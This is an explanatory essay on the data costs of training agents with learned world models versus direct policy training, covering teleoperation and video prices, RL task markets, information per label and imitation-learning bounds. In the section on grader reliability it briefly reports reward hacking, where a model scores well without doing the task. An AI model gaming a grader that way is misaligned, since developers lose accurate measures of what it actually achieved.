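# Learning a World Model or Training a Policy Directly: What Each Costs in Data

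## Two ways to train an agent and the data each one needs

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal. Warehouse robots, chess programs and language models that operate a web browser are all examples. Engineers usually build the part that chooses actions by training a neural network, and they have two broad options. They can train a *policy*, which maps the agent's observations to actions, or a *world model*, which predicts what happens next given the agent's action. With a world model, they then search for good actions by comparing their predicted outcomes.

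The choice matters because the two options draw on different data. Recordings of the world are plentiful, though they weren't made to train agents. Recordings of a skilled person doing the right task, with every command logged, are scarce because someone has to produce them specially. If a world model can learn from the plentiful kind, it may considerably reduce the need for the scarce kind. The size of that reduction, and the drawbacks that come with it, are less obvious than they look.

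The term "world model" has more than one meaning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) goes back to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. According to the paper, reinforcement learning researchers often use the term narrowly, for a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, while others mean a general-purpose simulator. The narrow meaning works better for counting data, provided the reward predictor is treated separately, because people often have to supply the data for it but mostly don't have to for the transition function.

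### A robot on a hundred squares

For example, a delivery robot might work on a warehouse floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid. The squares are numbered row by row, from 1 in the south-west corner to 100 in the north-east corner, where the delivery door is. The robot can move north, south, east or west.

- The *state* $s$ is the square the robot stands on.
- The *action* $a$ is one of the four moves.
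- The *transition* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing on square $s'$ after making move $a$ on square $s$. Going east from a dry square always works. Square 45 is wet, say, and there the wheels spin one time in ten and the robot stays put.
- The *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores the move: −1 for every move, plus 100 for the one that reaches the door.
- The *horizon* $T$ is the number of moves before the run ends, say 50.
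- The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each move on each square.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

From the south-west corner the shortest trip takes 18 moves and scores 82. A robot that wanders about for all 50 moves scores −50.

Real robots rarely see the state directly. They receive camera frames and have to work from the history $h_t$ of observations $o$ and actions so far, together with a description $g$ of the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) develops the whole subject in this partially observed setting. On a floor this small, however, lookup tables are enough. A policy that always makes the same move on a given square is a table with 100 rows, each holding the move for one square. The world model is a table with 400 rows,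 one for each pair of square and move, recording where the robot ends up.

So the world model is the bigger table, though whether it needs more samples in general is a question for theory. The case for learning it anyway is that filling it in takes no skill.

### Training the policy directly

The plainest method is *behaviour cloning*, supervised training of a policy to give the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. It needs *demonstrations*: recordings of a competent person or system doing the task, with an *action label*, a record of which command was given, at each moment. Suppose a warehouse worker drives the robot to the door 30 times from random squares. The average trip takes about 9 moves, so the worker produces about 270 pairs of square and move. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the worker's moves as probable as possible:

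$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

When the cloned policy is a table, training it means counting the worker's actions in each square. If the worker went east from square 45 three times and north once, the policy goes east from there with probability 0.75. Training does not use rewards or the squares where the worker landed as targets.

Zhu lists the weaknesses. One is *coverage*, meaning how well the training data include the situations and actions that the final agent will meet. On squares the worker never crossed, the table has no entries and a neural network has to extrapolate. Errors also compound, since one bad move can put the robot on an unfamiliar square, where the next move is likely to be worse. And nothing in the objective can make the policy better than its teacher, so if the worker always detours around a shelf that was removed last year, the robot will too.

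An expert can fill gaps in the training data by correcting the robot during practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard procedure, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The robot drives under its current policy, the expert gives the right move for every square it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the training set. The cycle then repeats. The new labels cover the squares the policy leads the robot to, but the expert has to keep supplying them for as long as the policy keeps changing. This is *per-decision feedback*, meaning a human judgement or correction of a single choice or a short stretch of behaviour. In a lighter form, the expert only marks moves as good or bad, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

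*Model-free reinforcement learning* dispenses with the teacher. It improves a policy, or an estimate of how valuable each move is, from rewards, without learning to predict the environment. In Q-learning, the textbook case, the robot keeps 400 numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward to come after making move $a$ on square $s$. After every real move it adjusts one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

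Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The landing square $s'$ enters the sum, but the robot keeps no table of where moves lead. (Policy-gradient methods instead raise the probability of moves from runs that turned out well.)

The data are the robot's own trials, each with a reward attached. If a sensor at the door issues the reward, nobody has to label trials once it is installed. If a person must inspect every delivery instead, each trial needs a human judgement. Murphy warns that such methods can be very "sample inefficient", which seems plausible here because the robot has only rewards of −1 to learn from until it first reaches the door by chance.

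### Fitting a world model and then choosing actions

The indirect route starts with triples of square, move and landing square. Training maximises the probability of what actually happened next:

$$\max_\theta \sum \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The table version is again built by counting. If 18 of 20 eastward moves from square 45 ended on square 46 and the other 2 left the agent there on square 45, the entry is 0.9 for square 46 and 0.1 for square 45.

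A world model learns what happens after an action, whether or not the action was a good idea. A log of the robot ramming the wall east of square 50 is therefore good evidence about the wall, but a policy trained to copy the actions in that log would learn to ram walls. The main attraction of prediction as a *training target* (what training pushes a network to output, whether actions, future observations, rewards or a mixture) is that failures and aimless driving are usable data.

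However, the contrast is with cloning, not with the direct route as a whole. As Murphy notes, reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset can also use suboptimal behaviour, and some of those methods are model-free, though they need rewards in the log. Aimless behaviour also doesn't guarantee coverage, since an hour of ramming one wall fills in one row out of 400.

Raw video makes the first step harder because it doesn't record the commands. Footage from a ceiling camera shows only where the robot went. A network can still learn to predict the next frame from the earlier ones, but Zhu points out that such a predictor averages over whatever the drivers in the recordings did. A prediction that the robot usually moves from square 45 to 46, and sometimes to 55, reflects the drivers' habits as much as the floor, and it doesn't help compare going east with going north.

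There are two common ways to make up for missing commands. The first is to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers an action from what came before and after it. Engineers train one on a small log that includes commands, then use it to label the rest of the footage. If the robot moves from square 45 to square 46, the command must have been east. But if it stays put in the south-west corner, the command may have been south or west, and the video can't show which. Footage of a forklift crossing two squares at once is even harder to label, because no command would make the robot do that. The second way is to infer *latent actions*, codes that stand in for the unrecorded action between two frames. Genie, a DeepMind model, learns such codes from unlabelled video. On the warehouse floor it might sort the changes into four codes, but somebody would still have to match the codes to commands.

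The next step is to specify the reward, which again requires people. They can write it by hand, which takes one line of code in the parcel-and-door example. They can use human judgements to train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes or behaviour as people would. Or they can infer a reward from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning), though Murphy notes that infinitely many reward functions fit the same expert's behaviour. If the warehouse staff also care about noise near the office and a clear fire exit, somebody has to supply those judgements too. The indirect route concentrates the human labour in this step and can greatly reduce it, but some is still needed.

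The last step uses the two models to choose actions. *Planning* does this at run time by searching over action sequences and predicting their results with the world model. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences of five moves and about 69 billion of 18 moves, so practical planners sample or prune the sequences, or stop early and estimate how good the square reached is. The robot then makes only the first move of the best sequence, observes where it landed and plans again.

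*Imagination training* does the computation before the agent has to act. The world model generates imagined runs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on them, optionally with the same Q-learning update. Dyna, an algorithm from 1990, applies that update to both real and imagined moves. The result is an ordinary policy that outputs an action immediately.

Now suppose the warehouse moves its door to the south-west corner. The worker's 30 trips all lead to the wrong place. The world model stays the same, and only the reward changes. Murphy says the advantage of planning is that a model fitted without any rewards can be used with any later reward, but that choosing actions becomes much slower. A policy trained in imagination has to be retrained, but without any new driving.

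The typical failure of this approach is *model exploitation*, in which the agent chooses actions that score well only because the learned model is wrong about them. Suppose nobody ever drove north from square 72, and the network wrongly predicts that this move puts the robot at the door. A search for the highest score will pick that move whenever it is within reach. One remedy is to score moves by $r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates how uncertain the world model is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Another is to alternate between driving with the current policy and refitting the model with the new recordings added. This second remedy relies on fresh data, so old recordings can replace new ones only for the situations and actions they cover.

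### Four kinds of data

The data in these steps fall into a rough order according to what a person has to add.

| Kind of data | On the warehouse floor | What a person adds | What it can train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Ceiling-camera footage | Nothing, once the camera is on | A predictor that cannot compare actions |
| Logs with actions | Any driving, good or bad, with the commands | A robot that records its commands; no skill | A world model, an inverse dynamics model |
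| Expert demonstrations | The worker's 30 trips | Skilled time for every trip | A cloned policy, and the models above |
| Per-decision feedback | The worker's verdicts on single moves | Attention to each choice, renewed as the policy changes | Corrections to a policy, a reward model |

Raw video is the clearest example of *observational data*, which consists of recordings of the world, or of people acting, without labels made for the agent. The kinds of data are ordered here by the human effort they require, which may not match their price, since an hour of robot time can be expensive even when nobody is steering the robot well.

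The rows also overlap, because a demonstration is a log with actions. Zhu extracts both kinds of training example from the same trajectory. The policy is trained to predict the action from the history and task, and the world model is trained to predict the next observation from the history and action. The world model's target is much larger. A command to a robot arm may consist of seven numbers, while a camera frame has hundreds of thousands of pixel values or more, so each recorded moment gives the world model far more to learn from. However, much of the frame is background, such as floor tiles. Murphy discusses the resulting "objective mismatch", in which a network of limited capacity lowers its prediction error by getting the background right and neglects the small moving object that matters for control.

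### Four meanings of "data-efficient"

People call a method data-efficient when it needs fewer samples, fewer human labels, cheaper data, or, more loosely, less computation. The warehouse example is enough to distinguish these meanings.

To learn a world model by trying each of the 400 pairs of square and move five times, the robot must make at least 2,000 moves. Cloning needs only about 270 samples from the worker's demonstrations, but all of them are human labels, while the world model needs none if somebody has written the reward by hand. Cloning also takes less computation, with one lookup per move instead of 1,024 imagined sequences. Model-free learning with a sensor at the door also needs no human labels, but it may need far more driving than either method. Which method is cheapest also depends on what the worker earns and how fast the wheels wear out. A simulator changes the comparison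 because driving in it takes only computation.

### Policies with prediction inside

Many current systems belong to both camps. Zhu shows why with the joint probability of the next observation and the action, which splits in two ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$$

The middle expression is a policy followed by a world model, so the robot picks a move and then predicts where it leads. The right-hand expression is video prediction followed by inverse dynamics, so the robot predicts the next square on a successful trip and then works out which move gets there. One network can learn all of these pieces, which is roughly what *world-action models* do. These are robot policies built on a pretrained video or world model that also outputs actions. The predictions don't have to be pictures.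 DeepMind's MuZero plans with learned predictions of rewards, the value of a position and the move that a search would favour.

Other policies contain no explicit predictor but start from a model pretrained by prediction. A *vision-language-action model*, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model and trained on demonstrations. A language model can learn a policy and a world model together. If an agent's history is written out as text, with observations and actions alternating, ordinary next-word prediction trains a policy on the action words and a world model on the observation words. Zhu cautions, however, that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions of what an unfamiliar action would do.

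Some recipes combine learning a world model with training a policy directly. Murphy describes the one behind Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Its developers fitted a world model to 2,500 hours of human play, with keyboard and mouse commands but no rewards. They then trained a policy by behaviour cloning and improved it by imagination training, with reward functions learned from the recordings' metadata. How much data such an agent needs depends on which stages of training are counted. Similarly, a team that adapts a pretrained network to the warehouse may collect only 30 demonstrations, but a full count would also include the data someone else used for pretraining.

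## What each kind of data costs to collect

The argument for learning a world model depends on observations being much cheaper to collect than demonstrations or judgments, and at the prices quoted in 2026, they are. An hour of raw video from a camera on a worker's head sells for $2 or $3, while an hour of steering a robot by remote control costs about $118. But turning the video into something a robot can learn from adds enough cost to close much of that gap.

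### Steering a robot by hand

*Teleoperation* is the usual way to make robot demonstrations. A person moves a set of controls, the robot's arms follow, and a computer logs the camera images and the commands. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the data closely match what the robot can do because they come from the robot. They are expensive because every hour of recording occupies a robot and a person. A station built on ALOHA, a low-cost design with two arms, costs about $20,000 according to *HumanScale* (2026), which also lists a trained operator, a staged scene and maintenance as expenses.

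The hourly price of $118 is second-hand. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) takes it from a report by the Silicon Valley Robotics Center, which put the cost, including overheads, at roughly $340 in early 2024 and $118 in March 2026. The same article gives a minimum data budget of $50,000 to $150,000 for a business pilot with 300 to 1,200 demonstrations. If the smallest budget goes with the fewest demonstrations and the largest with the most, that is at least $125 per demonstration, enough to buy more than an hour at $118 an hour. Robot demonstrations typically take a minute or two. The budget presumably covers much more than recording, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the hourly price as rough.

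The labour is easier to measure. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), teleoperation took about 48 seconds per demonstration, including the time to reset the scene, so 150 demonstrations took two hours. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 38 episodes per person-hour from a team of two, or one every 47 seconds for the team. Only about 14 minutes of each person-hour became footage.

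Large robot datasets take a long time to record. According to Tech Times' figures, Google ran 13 robots for 17 months to record 130,000 episodes for RT-1, an early robot policy, which is about 590 per robot per month. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), Allshire, Singh and colleagues released a collection of similar size, ABC-130K. It has 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours, recorded on a pair of inexpensive arms. At $118 per hour of footage, it would cost about $420,000. At 14 minutes of footage per person-hour, it would take some 15,000 person-hours, or between seven and eight years of full-time work for one person. A company can easily afford that, and the ABC team developed its models on an internal corpus of 7,000 hours.

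### Filming people instead

Data collection is faster without a robot, when a person wears a head-mounted camera and does the task by hand. This produces *egocentric* video, shot from the wearer's point of view. In the comparison from *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, one person recorded about 45 minutes of video per hour and completed 214 episodes, more than five times the teleoperators' rate. The advantage was smaller in *EgoHumanoid* (2026), where people wearing a headset collected demonstrations about twice as fast as operators steering a humanoid robot.

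Pay for filming everyday tasks varies widely. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a job that pays $80 for two hours of footage. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, describes a sewing worker who gets an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera while she does her normal job.

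An hour of raw footage can sell for less than an hour's wage. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, Manish Agarwal, whose company prepares such data, says that the price fell within a year from between $6 and $10 an hour to between $2 and $3. Footage can sell for so little partly because an employer may already be paying for the work being filmed. A garment factory pays for the sewing, for example, so the buyer of the video pays only for the camera and a small bonus. When a firm hires people to do assigned chores such as washing dishes, the price has to cover their work too, and the footage is in effect a demonstration without action labels.

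Some firms use wearable devices as a compromise. A worker straps on an exoskeleton or holds a copy of the robot's gripper, and sensors log movements that the robot can repeat. Chen reports in *Take Ten-Thousand* that Generalist AI, an American robotics company, used 1,000 workers to collect more than 250,000 hours of data this way within six months, or about 250 hours per worker on average.

Developers pay nothing to capture video that is already on the web, only to find and process the useful parts. Simulation can also turn a small amount of filming into a large amount of training data. The Real2Sem2Real team needed one minute of a person's time to film and scan a task. After about 25 minutes of processing, a single graphics processor generated 2,000 simulated robot episodes in two hours. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704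 hours of simulated manipulation, more than all of ABC-130K. The researchers used only rigid and jointed objects because simulators still handle cloth, rope and food poorly.

### How much already exists

In September 2026 Understanding AI described ABC-130K as the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks. Pooling datasets helps only a little. *MM-ABC* (2026) combines 12 datasets covering 17 kinds of robot, and has 5,166 hours of data after cleaning.

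Text is far more plentiful. Potter cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of good, accessible text. Someone who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 15 billion hours to read it all, about four million times the length of ABC-130K. An hour of reading and an hour of folding shirts aren't comparable units, but the difference is so large that even a very rough comparison is informative.

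Human video lies in between, and it is growing quickly.

| Collection | Hours | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Teleoperation |
| Datasets pooled in *MM-ABC* | 5,166 | Recordings from 17 kinds of robot |
| Generalist AI's collection | Over 250,000 | Wearable devices |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Curated human video, mostly egocentric |
| Micro1's monthly intake | Over 160,000 a month | Paid chores filmed by about 4,000 people |
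| JD.com's target | 10,000,000 in two years | Filming by up to 600,000 people |

Micro1, a data company, takes in 45 times as much data as ABC-130K contains every month. But its vice president of robotics data told Yang that robots probably need billions of hours of data. His estimate isn't neutral, because his company sells that data.

### What the low price leaves out

Raw hours overstate the supply because buyers discard much of the footage. Ravi Rajalingam, who runs the annotation company Objectways, told Yang that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics gave The Business Times a much lower figure of five minutes or less per hour, arguing that a robot can learn little from vision beyond where an object is, how to approach it and whether the task is complete. *RxBrain* (2026) started with a public collection of more than 13,000 hours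 from handheld grippers and used 2,558 of them after verification. *SiMDex* (2026) kept 12.4 hours of teleoperation data from a raw collection about twice that size, mainly because the operators had been clumsy in the early sessions.

Repetitive footage is also wasteful, though less obviously. Factories standardise as much as they can, so after a few days of filming one assembly line there may be little left to learn from it. A world model trained on a thousand hours of the same seam would predict that seam very well but might learn little about others.

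An anonymous industry expert quoted by Chen says a raw hour costs about 100 yuan ($14 at seven yuan to the dollar) and a usable hour costs 500 to 700 yuan ($70 to $100). According to 易, data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour ($14 to $43). The two accounts don't agree, perhaps because Chen's expert defines "usable" more strictly. The HumanScale paper treats cleaning as a one-time computing cost that developers can automate. If that is right, the price of a usable hour should fall towards the price of a raw one. Suppliers still trim, label and anonymise footage before robotics companies can use it.

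This footage is also cheap partly because some of the people filmed are not paid or not asked for consent. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a woman packing aprons in an Indian textile factory learns from the reporter that her camera is recording her hands to train robots. Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot* describes a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories, where workers received no payment for recordings that were later sold to technology companies. None of the companies the Guardian contacted said it had asked the workers directly for consent. If courts or legislators require consent and a fee, the price of this footage will rise. Filming at home raises other privacy problems. Buyers also can't always be sure of getting the exclusive data they paid for, since some suppliers resell datasets they had promised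 to one customer.

Head-camera video also lacks the commands a robot's motors would need to achieve what the hand did. One remedy is *retargeting*, in which software estimates the hand's position in each frame and converts it into movements of a robot's hand. These movements are pseudo-labels, so any error in the estimated pose becomes an error in the training data. Inverse dynamics models can also supply the commands, but somebody has to pay for the log of actions they are trained on, as OpenAI did when it hired contractors to play Minecraft.

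Video also doesn't record touch or force. It can show that a cook picked up an egg, but not how hard the fingers pressed. Gloves and wrist sensors can record this, though they cost more than a phone on a headband and are harder to distribute by the thousand. Teleoperation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Potter points out that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their demonstrations of delicate work tend to be clumsy.

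The last requirement that is easy to overlook is computation, which depends on the network at least as much as on the data. Allshire and colleagues trained a smaller policy that took about 0.7 trillion arithmetic operations per training example and one built on a pretrained image-and-text model that took about 7 trillion. Predicting whole frames can add more computation because the network has to produce pictures as well as commands.

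### What feedback on a language model costs

A language model's observational data are mostly text that already exists, so the human labour goes into demonstrations and judgements. The price of a preference comparison, in which someone reads two answers and picks the better one, is the reader's wage multiplied by the time it takes. If an annotator earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a pair of short answers, each comparison costs $1. If a lawyer earns $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes to compare two contracts, that comparison costs $50, and a demonstration in which the same lawyer spends two hours writing a sample contract from scratch costs $300. These wages and times are invented, but they show why the price depends so heavily on the subject. Some websites get comparisons for free by letting the public vote.

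Reinforcement-learning tasks have something like a market price. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that decides whether the model succeeded. The environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a shopping site. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered views from 18 people at companies that build or buy tasks and environments. Several agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 for rare and especially complex ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts a copied website at about $20,000 and says that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would cost at least several million dollars in total. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One environment can serve hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 copy shared by 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

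Once built, a grader needs no more labour than the sensor on the warehouse door, so most of the later expense is computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates it by assuming that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and pays $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If developers reuse the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells environments and uses the estimate to argue that customers should pay for better ones, so it benefits from a high estimate. With 50,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be $240.

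A reliable grader is also hard to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and one founder said it takes many iterations to close the loopholes. A copied website is in effect a world model that engineers have written by hand. A learned model of how websites respond could replace the $20,000 copy, but somebody would still have to supply the grader.

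### How many bits a label carries

A second argument for observation concerns how much each item can teach. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A training signal with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A comparison between two answers therefore carries at most one bit, and so does a pass/fail result. For a Minecraft agent that controls 23 keys, each pressed or not, and chooses among 121 classes of mouse movement, the label on a single action carries at most

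$$\log_2\!\left(2^{23} \times 121\right) = 23 + 6.9 \approx 30 \text{ bits.}$$

A predicted frame can carry far more information. The policies trained on ABC-130K take in three images of 224 by 224 pixels at each moment, which is about 3.6 million bits at 24 bits of colour per pixel. The true figure is much lower because neighbouring pixels look alike and most of each frame repeats the last one, but it is still far above 30 bits.

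A pass/fail result often falls short of one bit. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.19 bits when it succeeds 3% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named a pass rate of 2 to 3% as the minimum for a useful task, so each attempt at the hardest useful tasks gives less than 0.2 bits on average.

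The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument famous in 2016 by comparing intelligence to a cake. Prediction without labels was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry, because a reward gives the machine only a few bits of information now and then. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued similarly that language models learn roughly one bit per episode from common reinforcement-learning methods.

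In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token, and picking one from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next one provides about 11 bits, and late in training, when the context makes most words predictable, perhaps 3. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before a grader returns a single bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, Ord estimates that pretraining provides about a million times as much information per token.

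However, Ord's ratio measures information per unit of computing and has no direct bearing on human labour, since an automatic grader returns its bits without human help. The bit count is an upper limit on what a network learns, because the network may not absorb everything it receives. A grader that awards partial credit can return more than one bit.

More importantly, some bits are more useful than others. Most of the bits in the warehouse footage describe background, such as floor tiles, that doesn't affect where the robot should go. Ord concedes the same about text, where many bits encode the exact wording of hasty internet comments. Twenty yes-or-no labels can identify one policy among a million candidates if each label rules out half of those remaining. No amount of footage can do this if the candidates differ only in how well they match what people want.

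Judging by what they pay, developers seem to value a bit of information from a training task much more than a bit of web video. On Mechanize's assumptions, a task is attempted 320 times over its lifetime, with each attempt returning at most one bit. The task costs $200 to $2,000 to buy and $2,400 in computing to run, so each bit costs at least $8 to $14.

However, details that are useless for one task may matter for the next, and a developer who doesn't yet know the next task can't tell which to discard. Ord hypothesizes that this is why pretraining gives models breadth, while reinforcement learning makes them very good at a few things.

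### Adding up the bill

The total cost of training an agent is the price of each kind of data times the quantity, plus computing:

$$C = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{u_k}\, n_k + C_{\text{computing}}$$

Here $k$ indexes the kinds of data, such as video, demonstrations and comparisons. $n_k$ is the usable quantity the agent needs, $p_k$ is the price of a raw unit, and $u_k$ is the share of raw units that survives filtering. When a quoted price already includes cleaning, $u_k$ is 1.

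Suppose a team wants a robot arm to tidy kitchens and trains a policy directly to imitate 1,000 hours of good teleoperation. Raw recordings cost $118 per hour, so if the team discards half of them, as in SiMDex, each good hour costs $236 and all 1,000 cost $236,000.

On the indirect route, the team buys 2,000 hours of egocentric video to learn how things in a kitchen respond when people handle them. It also needs 100 good hours of teleoperation ($23,600) to connect the video with the robot's commands, and 10,000 comparisons ($10,000 at an assumed $1 each) to learn what people count as tidy. The teleoperation and comparisons together cost $33,600. The cost of the video depends on which price the team accepts. The quantities are made up, but every price except that of the comparisons comes from the sources above.

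| Price of video | Per hour | Indirect route, before computing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw footage, from The Business Times | $2 to $3 | $37,600 to $39,600 |
| Data sold in China, from 易 | $14 to $43 | $61,600 to $119,600 |
| Usable footage, from Chen | $70 to $100 | $173,600 to $233,600 |

The indirect route costs about a sixth as much as the direct one at raw prices, but it saves only $2,400 with Chen's highest figure. Any extra computing for a world model trained on twice as many hours of recordings has to be paid for out of that saving.

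On the same figures, the indirect route replaces 900 hours of teleoperation, which leaves the team $202,400 for video after paying for the comparisons. If video costs $2.50 an hour, the team breaks even at about 90 hours of video for each hour of teleoperation replaced. If it costs $70 to $100 an hour, the break-even point is about two to three hours. Any extra spending on computing lowers these break-even points.

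## What theory proves about the number of samples needed

Theorists can prove how much data a method needs, but only in idealised problems, most of which resemble the warehouse example more than the kitchen one. Their totals aren't forecasts for a real robot, but it is useful to know how those totals grow as tasks get longer, as the number of possible situations increases, or as the developer tolerates less error.

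Most of this work gives every move a reward between 0 and 1, so a run of $H$ moves scores between 0 and $H$. ($H$ is the horizon, $T$ in the warehouse notation.)

### How small errors add up

Theorists usually measure a world model's error at one step by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. An eastward move from wet square 45 succeeds with probability 0.9, so a model that predicts 0.85 has an error of 0.05 there.

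Suppose the error is at most $e$ for every pair of state and action. Run the same policy on the real floor and in the model, starting from the same square. The first reward is identical, because nothing has moved yet. After one move the two distributions over squares can differ by $e$, after two moves by $2e$, and so on, so the average reward for move $t$ can differ by at most $(t-1)e$. Adding these up limits the gap between the policy's real value $V$ and its predicted value $\hat V$:

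$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,e \;=\; \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}$$

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a model's estimate of a policy's score can be from the true score, given the model's error on each move. For 100 moves and an error of 0.001 per move, the limit is 4.95 points out of a possible 100. A policy chosen by planning with the model can score up to 9.9 points below the best policy, because the planner may overrate the policy it picks by 4.95 points and underrate the best one by the same amount.

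To estimate by counting with a typical error of 0.001, the robot would have to try the eastward move from square 45 about 90,000 times. On dry squares, one try is enough because every attempt ends the same way.

Cloned policies have a similar problem. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of an argument that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell made in 2010. Suppose the clone picks the wrong move with probability $e$ at each step. In the worst case a single mistake takes it somewhere the worker never went, and it earns nothing from then on. The first mistake comes at move $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

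$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \frac{eH(H+1)}{2}$$

With the same 100 moves and $e = 0.001$, the sum is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible loss with either approach, so compounding error alone is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

Expert correction during practice can reduce the loss to order $eH$, as Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 when they introduced DAgger. The reduction depends on a number $\mu$, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines as the most that one wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. In the warehouse, a wrong turn usually adds two moves, one out and one back. Beside an open stairwell, one wrong turn could end the run, so $\mu$ would be close to $H$ and corrections would no longer improve the bound.

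| Method | What $e$ measures | Possible loss | With $H=100$, $e=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a world model | Error in predicting the next state, after any action | $eH(H-1)$ | 9.9 |
| Cloning | Chance of a wrong move where the expert goes | About $eH^2/2$ | 4.9 |
| Cloning with corrections | Chance of a wrong move where the policy itself goes | About $\mu eH$ | 0.1 if $\mu = 1$ |

Since $e$ measures something different in each row, the table doesn't rank the methods. A developer also has to know how much data it takes to make each kind of error small.

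### When cloning escapes the penalty

Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic penalty on cloning comes partly from the way people had analysed it. They consider an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do. They also assume that the network is able to represent the expert's policy. If training maximises the log-probability of the expert's moves, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's loss after $n$ demonstrations is at most

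$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent. The horizon $H$ doesn't appear in the formula. If only the delivery earns a point, $R$ is 1 and a long trip takes no more demonstrations than a short one. If every move can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

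The proof compares whole runs. If the clone and the expert start on the same square, they stay together until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is steering, and the clone can lose at most $R$ afterwards. The older analysis limited the error per step, then multiplied by the number of steps. Longer demonstrations didn't help, because the moves within a demonstration depend on each other and the limit per step needn't fall as demonstrations get longer. The new analysis limits the chance of any disagreement in a whole run, without multiplying by the number of steps. Its result concerns how many demonstrations are needed to make any disagreement in a run unlikely. A clone that errs independently once in a thousand moves can still lose 4.9 points on average in a hundred moves.

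Guarantees like this are very conservative. On the warehouse floor, there are $4^{100}$ ways to assign one of four moves to each of 100 squares. The formula requires about 11,400 trips for a 95% guarantee that the clone fails no more than one in ten of the deliveries the expert would complete. It would probably be enough for the worker to cross every square a few times.

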